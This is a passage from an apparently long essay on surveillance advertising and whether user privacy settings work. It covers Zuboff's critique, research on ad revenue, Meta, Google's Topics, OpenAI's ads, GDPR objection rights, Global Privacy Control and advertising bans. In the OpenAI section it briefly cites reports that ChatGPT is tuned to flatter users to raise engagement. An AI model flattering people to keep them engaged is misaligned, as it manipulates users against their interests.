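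Service and surplus are also hard to separate in practice. When Mousavi and colleagues sorted the files that social networks hold on their users, far more served both advertising and other purposes than advertising alone. Because the same records usually serve both, a company couldn't offer a button that deletes only the surplus, but it could offer one that stops it from using those records for ads.

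### The objection to owning one's data

Zuboff thinks that giving people ownership of their data or stronger rights over it, as many reformers propose, would make matters worse, because such rights begin only after a company has turned someone's experience into data. People who bargain over the terms accept the taking, and so "legitimate the original sin". She compares this bargaining to negotiating how many hours a day a seven-year-old may work in a factory.

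Her second objection is that even if Ruth owned everything she had given to Meta, she would not own the surplus or the predictions drawn from it, or control what happened to those predictions in the auction. Her third is that poor people would sell their data while richer people kept theirs. She cites Google contractors who offered homeless people $5 to scan their faces.

The second objection is the strongest, and it doesn't depend on the rest of the theory. Even if a person fully owns the data about her page visits, an ad delivery model that has already learned from that data can keep predicting what she will buy.

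The comparison with child labour is less fair. A child's consent to factory work counts for nothing, so the comparison only works if an adult's consent to profiling also counts for nothing, which is the point in dispute. Tom, for example, is an adult who likes his bicycle ads. Zuboff is also inconsistent on this point, because her own remedy is a legal right for each person to decide whether any part of their life becomes data at all. That is a form of user control, applied before collection and enforced by courts. She therefore objects to control that the company grants after it has collected the data.

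Some evidence supports her suspicion that such control makes people more accepting of data collection. Farke and colleagues found that people worried less about Google's data collection after looking at their own profile page, although nothing about the collection had changed. Her argument would also predict that people with a settings page are less inclined to support regulation, but nobody seems to have tested this.

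### Four steps

Naughton (2019), in *The goal is to automate us*, quotes Zuboff's best-known remark on the subject. Asking surveillance capitalists for privacy, she says, is "like asking a giraffe to shorten its neck". Behind the giraffe is an argument with four steps:

1. The company's revenue depends on people's attention and on data about their behaviour.
2. Settings that effectively let people withhold these reduce that revenue.
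3. The company designs the settings.
4. So the company will tend to blunt them.

A company can steer users' privacy choices without mind control or any intent to mislead. Suppose a team at a social network tests two versions of a consent screen on a million people each. Both are lawful and seem clear enough. One costs the company 3% of its revenue from those users and the other 1%, so the team keeps the second. After twenty such tests, the screen will be very good at getting people to accept.

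A company might blunt a setting by making it hard to find, attaching a penalty to it, letting it do less than its name suggests, or moving the data to a system the setting doesn't reach. Only the last two are failures of the setting itself, since the first two leave a working setting that hardly anyone uses.

The first step clearly holds for Meta, which earns about 98% of its revenue from advertising. The third is usually true, but Apple is an exception. In 2021 Apple, which earns most of its money from sources other than advertising, began requiring iPhone apps to ask before they track people. Apple wrote the question, and most estimates suggest that a majority of people refused. Meta told investors early the next year that the change would cost it about $10 billion in 2022, or nearly 9% of that year's revenue. Apple also had an interest in the outcome, because it sells ads, and in 2025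 France's competition authority fined it €150 million over the way it had introduced the question. Still, it seems very unlikely that Meta would have asked its users that question in those words.

### What a refusal costs

The second step requires numerical evidence, and the available estimates differ. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Shaoyin Du (2020), in *Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising*, found that ads shown to Americans who had used the advertising industry's own opt-out earned 52% less than ads shown to comparable people who had not. Veronica Marotta, Vibhanshu Abhishek and Alessandro Acquisti (2019) found that one large media company earned only about 4% more when a visitor had a tracking cookie.

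Part of the difference comes from whose revenue was measured. The media company in the second study received only what was left after middlemen took their cut, so most of the extra value of tracking may have gone to the middlemen. Another part comes from advertisers' ability to move their spending. If one person in a hundred refuses tracking, advertisers can spend the same budget on the other ninety-nine, and the refuser's slots become cheap. If everyone refuses, advertisers have no tracked users to switch to, and prices may hold up. The loss from one refusal is therefore a poor guide to the loss from a rule that applies to everyone.

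For Meta, the most direct evidence comes from its advertisers. *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers* (Nils Wernerfelt and colleagues, 2025) compares campaigns that could use data from other companies' sites with campaigns limited to activity on Meta's own apps. Without the outside data, the typical cost of winning one additional customer rose from about $44 to $60. Advertisers facing that increase will presumably bid less.

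Meta's statements to investors suggest the same. In Meta's *First Quarter 2026 Results Follow Up Call* (2026), the finance chief, Susan Li, said that the revised choice of less personalised ads in Europe would reduce revenue more in the second quarter than in the first, because the company had still been introducing it during the first. An analyst had asked how large the effect might be, but Li did not give a number. Meta's worldwide advertising revenue still grew by 26% in the third quarter.

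Li expected ads on WhatsApp to earn much less than ads in Instagram Stories, partly because they reach poorer countries and partly because targeting would be weaker for people who had not linked WhatsApp to the Accounts Center. Zoltan advised people to keep WhatsApp out of the Accounts Center if they did not want their chats with Meta AI to affect their ads elsewhere. The choice that protects these users therefore also reduces the company's ad revenue.

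A setting's cost to a company also depends on how many people use it. If all users are equally valuable, the share of revenue lost equals the share of people who refuse times the share of revenue lost on each of them. The first row below uses figures from Johnson and colleagues, who found that people who had opted out accounted for only 0.23% of ads shown. The other rows are invented. The last column applies each loss to the $63 billion Meta earned from ads in the third quarter of 2026.

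| People who refuse | Revenue lost on each | Total loss | In Meta's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23% | 52% | 0.12% | $75 million |
| 20% | 52% | 10.4% | $6.6 billion |
| 20% | 10% | 2% | $1.3 billion |

A company has very little reason to sabotage a switch that about one person in 430 uses, because it would risk a scandal to save almost nothing. It has much more reason once a fifth of its users opt out, and it can then protect itself by lowering the figures in either of the first two columns. The argument therefore predicts working switches that few people use and, if many people start to use them, pressure to make each opt-out less effective.

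### An experiment with 1,810 Facebook users

Companies could reply that people don't want to use the settings because targeted ads suit them. *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2026) offers the best evidence for that view. The researchers recruited 1,810 American Facebook users, who installed a browser extension that could alter their feeds. For six weeks the extension only recorded what they saw and did. The researchers then randomly assigned them to groups. In one group, the extension hid nearly all ads. In another, it replaced many of each person's ads with ads that Facebook had shown to somebody else. Each treatment group had its own control group, and the changes lasted about nineteen weeks.

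Hiding ads had little effect on how long people spent on the site. Ads had made up about 13% of what people saw, and the extension cut that by 82%. People then spent about 6% more time on the site, or roughly 40 seconds a day. This increase was too small to distinguish from chance in the main analysis, but it was clearer in two others that reduced the influence of a few very heavy users. Dividing 6% by 82% gives an elasticity of about 0.07, so a 10% cut in ads brings less than 1% more use. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar elasticity, 0.094, in an experiment in which Facebook removed ads for a random 0.5% of its users over nine years.

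Replacing the ads had a larger effect. Clicks on ads fell by 0.25 standard deviations. Time on the site did not change noticeably in the first six weeks, but over the whole nineteen weeks it was 13% lower than in the control group, or about 1.7 minutes a day. The researchers suggest that people gradually came to expect less of the site as they kept seeing irrelevant ads.

They also asked people how much money they would want to give up Facebook for four weeks. Neither change to the ads affected the answer. They then used the results to simulate an ad-free, subscription version of Facebook. It made about the same profit as the real one and left users worse off, mainly because people are far more sensitive to prices than to ads. The researchers conclude that the persistence of advertising "does not appear to reflect consumer exploitation".

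The funding came from research programmes at the University of Chicago and Columbia, the Program on Economics & Privacy at George Mason University's law school, and the Marketing Science Institute, which member companies support. None of these funders is a platform, and the researchers registered their main analyses in advance. There is therefore no need to suspect the result, though its exact scope matters.

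The 13% loss is less certain than it sounds. When the researchers accounted for similarities between each person's days, the effect was no longer statistically significant in the main analysis, although it remained so in the version that gave heavy users less weight. The extension worked only on desktop computers and could not replace video ads.

More importantly, the people whose ads were replaced did not know it, and Facebook kept profiling them, so they lost relevant ads without gaining privacy. Someone who turns off profiling deliberately gives up relevant ads for more privacy. Hannah might well spend more time on Facebook if it stopped showing her ads for cots. The experiment shows that the average user gets some value from relevant ads, but it doesn't measure how much people who want to refuse profiling would value being able to do so.

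The simulation also depends heavily on an assumed ratio of 0.05. People usually demand far more to give something up than they would pay to get it, so the researchers multiplied each person's answer by that ratio. Someone who wanted $100 to leave Facebook for a month was assumed to be willing to pay $5 to stay. The ratio comes from earlier research, but the subscription would look much better if it were 0.2. The simulations also left out another alternative to profiling, which a working switch would create: a free service that shows ads chosen without a profile.

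Zuboff reads the same behaviour differently. Of the 48 prominent surveys on privacy she counts in Europe and the United States between 2008 and 2016, 46 found substantial majorities in favour of more privacy and more control over personal data. She argues that people keep using the services because they have no comparable alternative and don't know what goes on behind them. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues take the gap between what people say and what they do as a sign that targeting does them little harm. The experiment can't show which reading is right, because its participants stayed on Facebook and were kept uninformed. It does support the second step of the incentive argument, because it suggests that a platform that stops matching ads to people loses clicks and perhaps, after a while, some of their time.

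It also uncovered a kind of inference that settings pages do not mention. Lasting differences between people accounted for about two-thirds of the day-to-day variation in how many ads they saw. The share of ads in the feed was nearly two percentage points lower for people whom the researchers' model predicted would be most easily put off by ads. This fits a platform that shows each person as many ads as they will tolerate. Tom, who doesn't mind ads, may be getting more of them for that reason, and he could not find or correct that inference in his settings.

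### Corrections and refusals

The second step holds only for some settings. If Ruth could change "parenting" to "gifts", the delivery model could predict her interests more accurately and show her ads for things she was more likely to buy. She would be happier with her ads and Meta would earn more from them. The same goes for telling a service that she has already bought the pram. A company would lose money by weakening controls like these.

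Refusals, by contrast, reduce the platform's revenue. In the invented auction for Hannah's attention, the cot ad was worth 18 cents per showing and its best rival 6 cents. If she could keep cot ads out of her feed, the platform would lose 12 cents each time it would have shown her one, because its inference about her was right.

A more precise version of the incentive argument is that companies are more generous with controls that tell them more about a person. TikTok's "Not Interested" button, which worked well in the audit by Kaplan and colleagues, fits this because each press gives the system information about the user. Instagram's "Your Algo" page fits too. The controls described on OpenAI's help page fit less well, because they allow a full refusal but no editing of topics. Facebook's "See less" button also fits poorly. It should give Meta useful information, yet Castleman and Korolova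 could not show that it changed the ads. Perhaps the button dates from an older system and nobody has had a reason to reconnect it.

Controls of the first kind help people get what they want from a system that is studying them. But the cases that matter most for agency, such as a lost pregnancy, an eating disorder or a gambling problem, call for controls of the second kind.

### A setting that came and went

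Google once built a control that looked rather good on both counts. In 2020 it announced that its Chrome browser would stop supporting third-party cookies, which let ad companies follow people from site to site. Its replacement, called Topics, moved the guessing onto the user's own device. Each week the browser inferred a few interests, such as "fitness" or "travel", from the sites the user had visited. It shared some of those interests with advertisers, but not the sites they were based on. Users could see the list in the browser's settings, remove any topic or turn Topics off.

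In 2021, Google staff tested controls over inferred ad interests with members of the public. In *User Attitudes Towards Controls for Ad Interests Estimated On-device by the Browser*, Lachner, Cheng and Olsauskas-Warren first showed nine people two designs, one that let them like or dislike each interest and one that let them remove it. Most preferred removal because they could tell what it would do. One participant said it was unclear whether a disliked topic would disappear. Adding interests by hand was unpopular because it meant telling the browser something it didn't already know.

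The researchers then surveyed 2,552 Chrome users in Britain and the United States about the chosen design. People felt more in control with it than with the existing cookie settings, even when those blocked third-party cookies. Almost a third were very or extremely confident that it would protect them from being individually identified, compared with 18% when all cookies were allowed. But blocking third-party cookies gave people just as much confidence. Participants judged only a picture of a settings page, always after seeing the cookie settings, so the survey measured their impressions of the idea. People already worried about privacy thought less of the design than others did.

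Google added Topics to Chrome in 2023. In July 2024 it dropped its plan to remove third-party cookies. In October 2025 it retired Topics and most of the project it belonged to, citing low adoption and industry feedback on the technology's likely value.

That explanation is believable, and it indirectly supports the incentive argument. Ad companies had little use for a handful of vague interests while cookies still gave them a list of the sites a person had visited, so Topics could succeed only if that better data disappeared. Google had wanted to remove it, but rival ad companies objected that this would make Google even stronger, because it had its own enormous store of first-hand records. Britain's competition authority took the concern seriously enough to supervise the whole plan. Topics failed because the businesses that buy predictions preferred more revealing ones and no law required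 the control, so it would be wrong to say that Google quietly killed it because it worked.

Users who had removed "fitness" from their list of topics lost the whole list. They could still block third-party cookies in Chrome, a cruder choice but one that the survey's evidence suggests is reassuring. Even so, the episode is a clear failure of security, because five years after the announcement nothing remained of a design that people had understood and liked, and they had no say in its removal.

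### New data, old switches

A company can weaken all its existing user settings without changing any of them, by collecting new data. On 16 December 2025 Meta began using people's conversations with its chatbot to choose the content and ads they see. It announced the change more than two months ahead but added no setting to refuse it. A person who had carefully reviewed her ad preferences in November would have found them unchanged, although Meta was now also using a much more revealing source of data.

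Meta left out the EU, the UK and South Korea, where data protection law is stricter, although the engineering would have been the same.

OpenAI's ads have provoked the most specific warning of this kind. Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had been a researcher at the company for two years, resigned in February 2026, the week it began testing ads. She explained why in a New York Times essay, reprinted in the Indian newspaper DT Next. She does not think advertising is wrong, and she accepts that it can keep a costly tool available to people who could not pay for it. Her concern is the material users have given ChatGPT. They have told it about their illnesses, their marriages and their beliefs about God, partly because they thought it had nothing to sell them.

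OpenAI's reply is in its published principles. The company promises to keep ads separate from ChatGPT's answers, and says it does not aim to maximise the time people spend in ChatGPT and puts their trust ahead of revenue.

Hitzig expects the first ads to follow these principles but doubts that later ones will. She thinks an ad-funded business gives OpenAI "strong incentives to override its own rules". She cites Facebook, which once promised users control over their data and a vote on policy changes. Facebook later abolished the votes, and the US Federal Trade Commission found that privacy changes the company had presented as giving people more control had made private information public.

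Facebook's user votes show how a company can keep a promise to the letter. Its rules made a vote binding only if 30% of all users took part. When Facebook proposed ending the system in 2012, about 670,000 people voted, and nearly nine in ten wanted to keep it. Because turnout fell short of the 300 million required from its billion users, Facebook ended the votes.

Hitzig's prediction has not been settled. Ten months after the first test, the personalisation switch and the free version without ads both remain. Advertisers' bids now help decide the order of the ads, but the principles did not rule that out. Hitzig also points to reports that the company already tunes ChatGPT to raise its number of daily users, probably by making it more flattering. The reports are a reason for concern about the commitment on engagement, but she offers no internal evidence for them.

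An argument that user settings will erode "eventually" is hard to refute, which should count somewhat against it. A fairer test is to ask what would happen if a fifth of ChatGPT's users switched personalisation off. OpenAI would then have a large sum at stake, and only its principles would give it a reason not to weaken the setting.

### Capitalism, monopoly or law

Several critics think Zuboff has found a real problem but blamed the wrong thing for it. Each disagrees with her about what threatens a user's settings.

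Evgeny Morozov, in *Capitalism's New Clothes* (2019), argues that Zuboff's theory is circular. Companies extract data because surveillance capitalism compels them to, and the evidence for surveillance capitalism is that companies extract data. He thinks ordinary competition for profit explains the same behaviour. He also thinks Zuboff is too kind to firms that make their money in other ways, as though capitalism without surveillance would serve customers well. Lucas, in *The Surveillance Business*, traces this leniency to her earlier work with James Maxmin, in which the heroes of business history are entrepreneurs who align themselves with what consumers already want.

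If Morozov is right, paying for a service will not make its settings safe. There is some evidence for this, since X kept recording events in other companies' apps for people on its ad-free plan. But the incentive argument withstands his criticism because it assumes only that companies want to make a profit. The source of that profit also affects what a company will willingly give up, which is why Apple could afford to let people refuse tracking and Meta could not.

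Cory Doctorow, a novelist and campaigner, disputes the idea of behaviour modification. In *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020), he argues that Zuboff wrongly believes ad companies when they tell advertisers they can make people buy things. In his view, the companies' power comes from being monopolies. They decide what billions of people see first, can lie to people who have nowhere else to look, and make it painful to leave. He proposes breaking them up and forcing them to let people take their contacts and messages elsewhere.

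Zuboff replies that breaking up the largest firms would produce smaller, more efficient surveillance capitalists and make room for new ones. In the economic model of Acemoglu and colleagues, a rival platform does not reliably reduce the harm, which partly supports her. The Facebook experiment is ambiguous. People who lost their ads or got irrelevant ones did not clearly move to or from competing social networks. That could mean that ads don't matter enough to make people move or, as Doctorow argues, that people cannot easily move.

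Doctorow probably has the stronger argument about settings. A user could leave a search engine in a minute if it broke its promises about profiling. People whose families and customers are all on Facebook most need it to honor their settings, but they are also the users it is least likely to lose if it doesn't.

In *The Law of Informational Capitalism* (2020), the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski disputes Zuboff's picture of the internet as a lawless frontier. She argues that law helped to build these companies from the start. Trade secrecy lets them hide how their models work, contract law lets them write terms that few users read and change them later, and American free-speech doctrine makes their handling of data difficult to regulate. Zuboff has since moved some way towards this emphasis on the state. *Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy* (2022) describes surveillance capitalism as what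 happened when American democracy "stood down", whereas Kapczynski holds that the law actively favoured the companies.

Her point explains why security is so often missing. The imaginary founder who could remove an excellent switch in an afternoon had a legal right to do so, because the terms of service allowed it and the courts would have enforced them. A company's power over its settings therefore depends on contract law as well as on technology and greed, and a different law would change that power without changing anybody's motives.

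### Whether trust is enough

Companies may still honour their settings because people would stop trusting them if they didn't, and a service that people don't trust will collect less data about them and lose advertisers. Lachner and colleagues cite research in which tools such as Google's My Activity page raised people's trust in the company. If trust leads people to share more, a company could profit from giving them a real choice.

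Trust responds to what people can see. Vaccaro and colleagues found that users were just as satisfied when the controls did nothing. A company can therefore earn much of that trust with the settings page alone. An outsider who wants to show that the page does nothing would need something like Castleman and Korolova's audit, which took 201 volunteers and was still inconclusive.

The figures from the earlier table illustrate this. Suppose that weakening a switch would save a company $6.6 billion a quarter, and that outsiders have a one in ten chance of proving it. On average the company gains unless exposure would cost it more than $66 billion. If so few people use the switch that weakening it would save only $75 million, a loss of just over $750 million is enough to deter the company. Fear of exposure is therefore less likely to protect a setting as more people use it.

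Being exposed for misleading users about privacy controls has not been very expensive so far. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle the Federal Trade Commission's charges that it had deceived users about their ability to control their personal information. It was a record penalty, but Facebook's revenue grew by 27% that year.

This argument treats companies as more indifferent than they are. The people who design these settings often care about them, and some, like Hitzig, resign and write to the newspapers, which makes exposure much more likely. Some promises are also much easier to check than others. Anthropic has said that it will never run ads in Claude, and a single ad would show users that it had broken its promise. OpenAI's promise to label ads and put them below the answer is nearly as easy to check. It is harder to check OpenAI's promise that ads do not influence the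 answer, or any company's promise that it has stopped using what it has guessed about Hannah.

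## Control backed by law, and other ways to pay for services

A law can turn a company's promise about Hannah into a duty and have a regulator or a court check it. Some laws give people rights over what companies infer about them. Others let a person refuse once and have her browser repeat the refusal to every site. Still others restrict advertising for everybody, so that nobody has to refuse. A service can also give up profiling voluntarily and earn money another way.

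### The right to object

A case very like Hannah's has already led to a lawsuit. In 2017 Tanya O'Carroll, a British human rights campaigner, learned that she was pregnant. Computer Weekly's *Meta settles lawsuit over surveillance business model* reports that Facebook was showing her ads about babies and motherhood before she had told her family and friends. In 2021 she wrote to Meta to object.

O'Carroll relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which Britain kept after leaving the EU. Under Article 21, anyone can object to the use of their personal data for direct marketing, including related profiling. This right is absolute, so the company has to stop, whereas it can contest other objections by arguing that its own reasons outweigh the person's. Meta refused, she sued, and Meta settled in March 2025, days before the trial. It agreed not to process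 her data for direct marketing or profile her for that purpose (Brick Court Chambers, *Meta agrees not to process tech expert’s data for direct marketing purposes*, 2025).

Meta had argued that its ads were not direct marketing because they target groups of at least 100 people, not individuals (Computing's *Facebook agrees to halt personalised ads for UK woman after legal challenge*). The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, intervened. It defines direct marketing as advertising "directed to particular individuals" and concluded that Meta's targeted ads qualify, according to a summary of its position, *O’Carroll v Meta*.

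Meta's argument covers only the advertiser's part. A pram shop may choose an audience of 100,000 people that includes both Ruth and her neighbour, but the delivery model then estimates a 0.7% chance that Ruth will buy and a 0.12% chance that her neighbour will. Only Ruth sees the pram, so it is hard to say that nobody directed the ad to her. However, because the case settled, no court has ruled on the point, and the ICO noted that its submissions were not a formal finding against Meta.

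If the ICO's view is correct, the right to object covers more than any free setting Meta offers. In the invented auction for Hannah's attention, the cot ad still won after she had deleted her own data, because the system could estimate her response from her age and town. Estimating how likely Hannah is to buy a cot is profiling, whichever facts go into the estimate. An objection should therefore stop the system from using the estimate, and the cot ad would lose. She would still see contextual ads.

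But the right had existed since 2018, and O'Carroll needed a lawsuit to use it. Indicator, a news site that covers online deception, concluded that anyone the GDPR protects can now email Meta an objection. The campaign group Good Law Project built a tool that sends one automatically, and the ICO, in its *Statement on O'Carroll vs Meta* (2025), invited people to complain if a company ignored their objections.

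But Meta then brought "consent or pay" to Britain, starting at £2.99 a month. *Targeted ads in the line of fire*, a commentary by the law firm Slaughter and May, notes that under the ICO's guidance organisations must let people object free of charge, but an objection under consent or pay can work "in the same way as withdrawing consent". Someone in Britain who withdraws consent from Meta must either pay or leave. People who object as O'Carroll did may therefore have to pay for what she got free.

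The right does much better on security, because Meta cannot repeal it. It is weak on understanding, because Hannah would have to know that the right exists and that "direct marketing" includes the ads in her feed, a point Meta's lawyers disputed.

### Making companies justify their guesses

An objection ends profiling for advertising altogether, so someone who objects to only one inference needs a different right. *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2018) observes that data protection law gives people far more power over the data they hand over than over the conclusions companies draw from it. The paper proposes a right that would apply to high-risk inferences, meaning those that damage a person's privacy or reputation, or that are hard to verify but are used for important decisions.

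Before drawing such an inference, the company would have to explain:

1. why the data is an acceptable basis for it;
2. why the inference is relevant to the purpose, and acceptable for it;
3. whether the data and the method are accurate and statistically reliable.

The person could then challenge an inference that failed.

Suppose a company infers that Hannah is pregnant from an article she read about folic acid and her searches for buses to a hospital, and uses this to sell her cots. This would easily pass the third test, since the predicted response rates match how people respond. Pregnancy is also clearly relevant to cots. The case therefore depends on whether it is acceptable to base advertising on someone's medical reading, and whether it is acceptable to target her because she is pregnant. Most people would probably say no to the first. But these are moral questions, and the answers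 depend on who gets to decide. A company would be lenient, a regulator would perhaps be strict, and two regulators might disagree.

The proposal's main advantage is that the company has to do the work, so Hannah would not need to foresee what soap and bus times reveal together. But it suits credit scores better than ads. A lender makes one prediction about one applicant and can explain it. An ad delivery model makes an estimate for each person and ad, billions of times a day, and none of these estimates contains the statement "Hannah is pregnant". A regulator could ask the company to justify the model as a whole, but an individual would then have no specific inference to challenge. The right also doesn't help someone who objects to a reasonable inference, because the company may use any inference that passes all three tests.

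### When a guess counts as sensitive

The GDPR gives extra protection to data that reveals such things as health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation. Companies generally need explicit consent to use it. The EU's Court of Justice has extended this protection to sensitive facts that can be inferred from other data.

In 2022, the Court considered a Lithuanian law that required some officials to publish declarations online, including their partners' names. It held that a partner's name can reveal a person's sexual orientation and therefore counts as sensitive data. In 2023, in Meta's dispute with the German competition authority, the Court applied the same reasoning to visits to websites and apps. It added that the protection applies even if the conclusion about the person is wrong or the company was not looking for it. A company with a delivery model, such as Meta, therefore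 could not defend itself by saying that it never labelled Hannah as pregnant.

In a third judgment, in October 2024, the Court ruled on a case brought by the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems. It held that a social network may not base advertising on all the personal data it has gathered, with no time limit and no distinction between types of data. National courts have to decide how long is too long. A person's history would then expire even if she never cleared it, something few settings provide.

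Under the Court's approach, it is hard to say where sensitive data ends. Reading an article about miscarriage clearly reveals something about health. A visit to a pram shop might too, though Ruth went there for her sister. If unscented soap and bus times also count, nearly every long record of behaviour is sensitive and gets the extra protection. Some privacy advocates would welcome that, but such a broad category would give regulators little help in deciding what to stop first.

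California has concentrated on letting people see the inferences businesses make about them. In March 2022 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, concluded in a formal opinion on the California Consumer Privacy Act that inferences a business draws internally are personal information if it uses them to build a profile of someone. The business must therefore disclose them to a person who asks what it holds about her, even if it drew them from public records. It need not reveal the algorithm that produced them.

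Ruth could use this to discover the label "parenting", and a later amendment lets her ask the company to correct inaccurate information. The right to delete is narrower, since it covers only what a business collected from her. None of these rights helps much with an embedding. If Meta had to send Ruth her list of numbers, she would see 0.9, −0.2, 0.4 and so on without knowing what they meant.

### Changing the law in Brussels

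The EU is now revising several of the laws that users' rights depend on. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR, the cookie rules and other digital laws. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Commission expects the changes to save businesses up to €5 billion by 2029, while critics see them as deregulation of privacy.

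Under one proposal, information would not count as personal data for a company that cannot reasonably identify the person behind it. An ad company may know someone only as browser 48213, with an interest in prams and a location in Leeds. If that record is not personal data for the company, the person has no right to see it, correct it or object to its use, although it can still determine which ads they see.

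The Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, agreed its position on 21 October 2026. White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reports that the Council kept the existing definition of personal data. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, describes the same text as containing a relative definition, backed by a new article on pseudonymised data (data with the names replaced by codes). Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* ("More AI training, less data protection"), says the Council only appeared to leave the definition alone. The practical effect will depend on how regulators apply the new article.

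None of this is law yet. The European Parliament has more than 1,000 amendments to work through, and Rudl expects it to settle its position in February, after which it must negotiate with the Council. The slow process protects people because removing a right from the GDPR also takes years and public votes, so those who rely on it have time to object, while the imaginary founder could remove a switch in an afternoon.

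### Refusing once

When people must exercise their rights company by company, they run into the problem Solove identified, that there are too many companies. A browser signal avoids this problem. The first widely used one, Do Not Track, dates from 2009. Every major browser adopted it, but no law required websites to obey it, and *SoK* (2025), a review of web tracking research, gives this as the reason it failed. Its successor, Global Privacy Control, has legal force in California and several other states.

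*Usability and Enforceability of Global Privacy Control* reports a survey in which 81% of participants correctly understood what the signal does and 94% said they would turn it on. These results are much better than studies of ad settings usually find, although people may not do what they say they would. From 2027, California will require browsers on both phones and computers to offer such a signal, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California's Opt Me Out Act* (2026).

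The signal can change which ad a user sees. In the earlier example with four clues, the pram ad was worth about $40 per thousand showings to Ruth and beat a rival worth $20. Her visit to the shop added 1.2 to her log-odds. If the signal had stopped the shop from reporting the visit to Meta, her total would have been −5.1, her click rate 0.61% and the ad's value about $12. The pram ad would then have lost, even if Ruth had not changed the "parenting" label.

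But the signal works only if shops obey it, and many don't. For Consumer Reports' *Mixed Signals*, four testers opened fresh browser accounts, made it look as though they were in Los Angeles or Denver, and switched the signal on. They put items in their baskets at 40 large retailers, left without buying, and then visited ten news and entertainment sites three times over a week. Twelve of the retailers appeared to target them with ads based on their shopping. The testers were almost certain about nine of these, usually because the ad showed the exact item they had left in the basket. One tester kept seeing the same T-shirt and ripped jeans from American Eagle.

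All the testers had the signal on, so the test cannot show how many more ads would have followed them without it, but it does show that the signal failed with some retailers. Pottery Barn said that the law lets people refuse ads based on their visits to several websites, and that its ads were of a different kind. If that is right, the signal does not stop the best-known type of ad that follows people around, and few of the 81% who thought they understood the signal would have guessed this.

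A larger audit, by the privacy organisation webXray, looked at cookies instead of ads. It examined web traffic in California in March 2026 and reported that Google ignored the signal 86% of the time, Meta 69% and Microsoft 50%, according to The Record's *Big tech fails to opt-out users requesting not to be tracked*. All three companies dispute this. Microsoft says that some cookies have operational uses, so a cookie's presence does not prove that anyone used it for ads. Meta says that the signal restricts data sharing, not data collection, and that Meta requires advertisers to send it only information they have the right to share.

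Meta has a point about the law, because the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2026) describes the signal purely as an opt-out from sale and sharing. But when the shop's pixel reports Ruth's visit to Meta, the shop is sharing her data, and Meta's answer amounts to saying that the shop should have stopped it. A person who presses one button can hardly tell which company failed to honor her choice.

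### What happens to companies that ignore it

California has begun to fine companies that fail to honor opt-outs. In November 2026 the car rental company Hertz agreed to pay $1.55 million for failing to process opt-out signals and for making it needlessly difficult to opt out (California Privacy Protection Agency, *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine*, 2026). Polaris, which makes off-road vehicles, paid $910,986. Investigators clicked "Decline All" on its site and found that Meta's tracking pixel still fired (De La Torre, *CalPrivacy's Polaris Enforcement*, 2026).

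The fines are small. Hertz takes in more than $8 billion a year, so its penalty was less than two hours' revenue. The other terms may do more good. Hertz must list the tracking tools on its sites and apps, test every three months whether opt-outs work on different browsers and phones, and publish how many opt-out requests came from signals. The retailer Filson had to stop passing data from people's devices to ad companies until it could certify that it complied. Such an order stops the targeted advertising that the company was trying to protect. The agency's investigators can also repeat their test at any time, so companies are far more likely to be caught than when only volunteers are looking.

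Since January 2026, California's regulations have also required a site to display whether it has honoured the signal, which people otherwise cannot tell. The site must apply the refusal to any profile linked to the browser, even one without a name, and to the person's account if she is logged in. If she later uses a phone without the signal, the company may not treat its absence as a change of mind. But Ron Wyden, a US senator, complained in a letter to state attorneys general that firms use unreliable location data to decide that a person lives in a state where the signal has no force.

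Europe has moved away from this approach. The Commission's Omnibus proposal would have obliged websites to honour consent signals from browsers, but the Council deleted that article. Rudl reports that Germany and France had opposed it because they feared for the European economy. The Council's text lengthens the list of cookies that need no consent and makes sites wait four months after a refusal before asking again. Rijo (2026) reports in *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix* that nineteen groups want the signal restored, with a separate choice for each company and each purpose.

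A signal backed by law does well on understanding. It also does well on free refusal, because people pay nothing for it and can keep using the site. It is secure wherever a legislature has acted. It is weakest on effect, partly because companies disobey and partly because the signal does not cover what Ruth does on Instagram itself. Lawmakers would have to extend the signal from sharing to profiling to cover that activity.

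### Bans

The EU's Digital Services Act sets two limits on advertising that users don't have to switch on. Online platforms may not show ads based on profiling to users they know with reasonable certainty to be minors. They also may not show anyone ads based on profiling that uses the GDPR's sensitive categories of data. There is no exception for people who consent.

In researchers' tests, TikTok obeyed the rule on minors for the ads it formally sells but not for other commercial videos. This ban also relies on an inference, because a fourteen-year-old who claims to be nineteen is protected only if the platform guesses that she is lying.

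The ban on using sensitive data has already removed some options from advertisers. In 2024, after campaigners complained and the Commission asked questions, LinkedIn stopped letting advertisers in Europe target people by their membership of LinkedIn groups, which can reveal politics, religion or health. Group membership was a category that advertisers could see and select, but a delivery model can learn that people who read about miscarriage respond to certain ads without anyone selecting a category. If regulators read the ban as widely as the Court reads the GDPR, platforms would have to keep data about such reading out of the model entirely. The ban covers only platforms such as social networks and marketplaces, not a newspaper's own website.

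Some legislators wanted to go much further. A group of members of the European Parliament campaigned for a complete ban on tracking-based ads, but only the two narrower bans became law. In the United States, the Banning Surveillance Advertising Act of 2022, which Congress did not pass, would have outlawed nearly all ad targeting except by broad location, such as a city, and by the content on the page.

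A ban does very well on the conditions that require something of users, because they don't have to find a page, understand it or pay to refuse. Its effect also doesn't depend on how many people press a button. Only a ban leaves the company with nothing to gain by wearing users down until they agree. Under every other remedy, a company can test many versions of its consent screen and keep the one that most people accept.

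### People who like their ads

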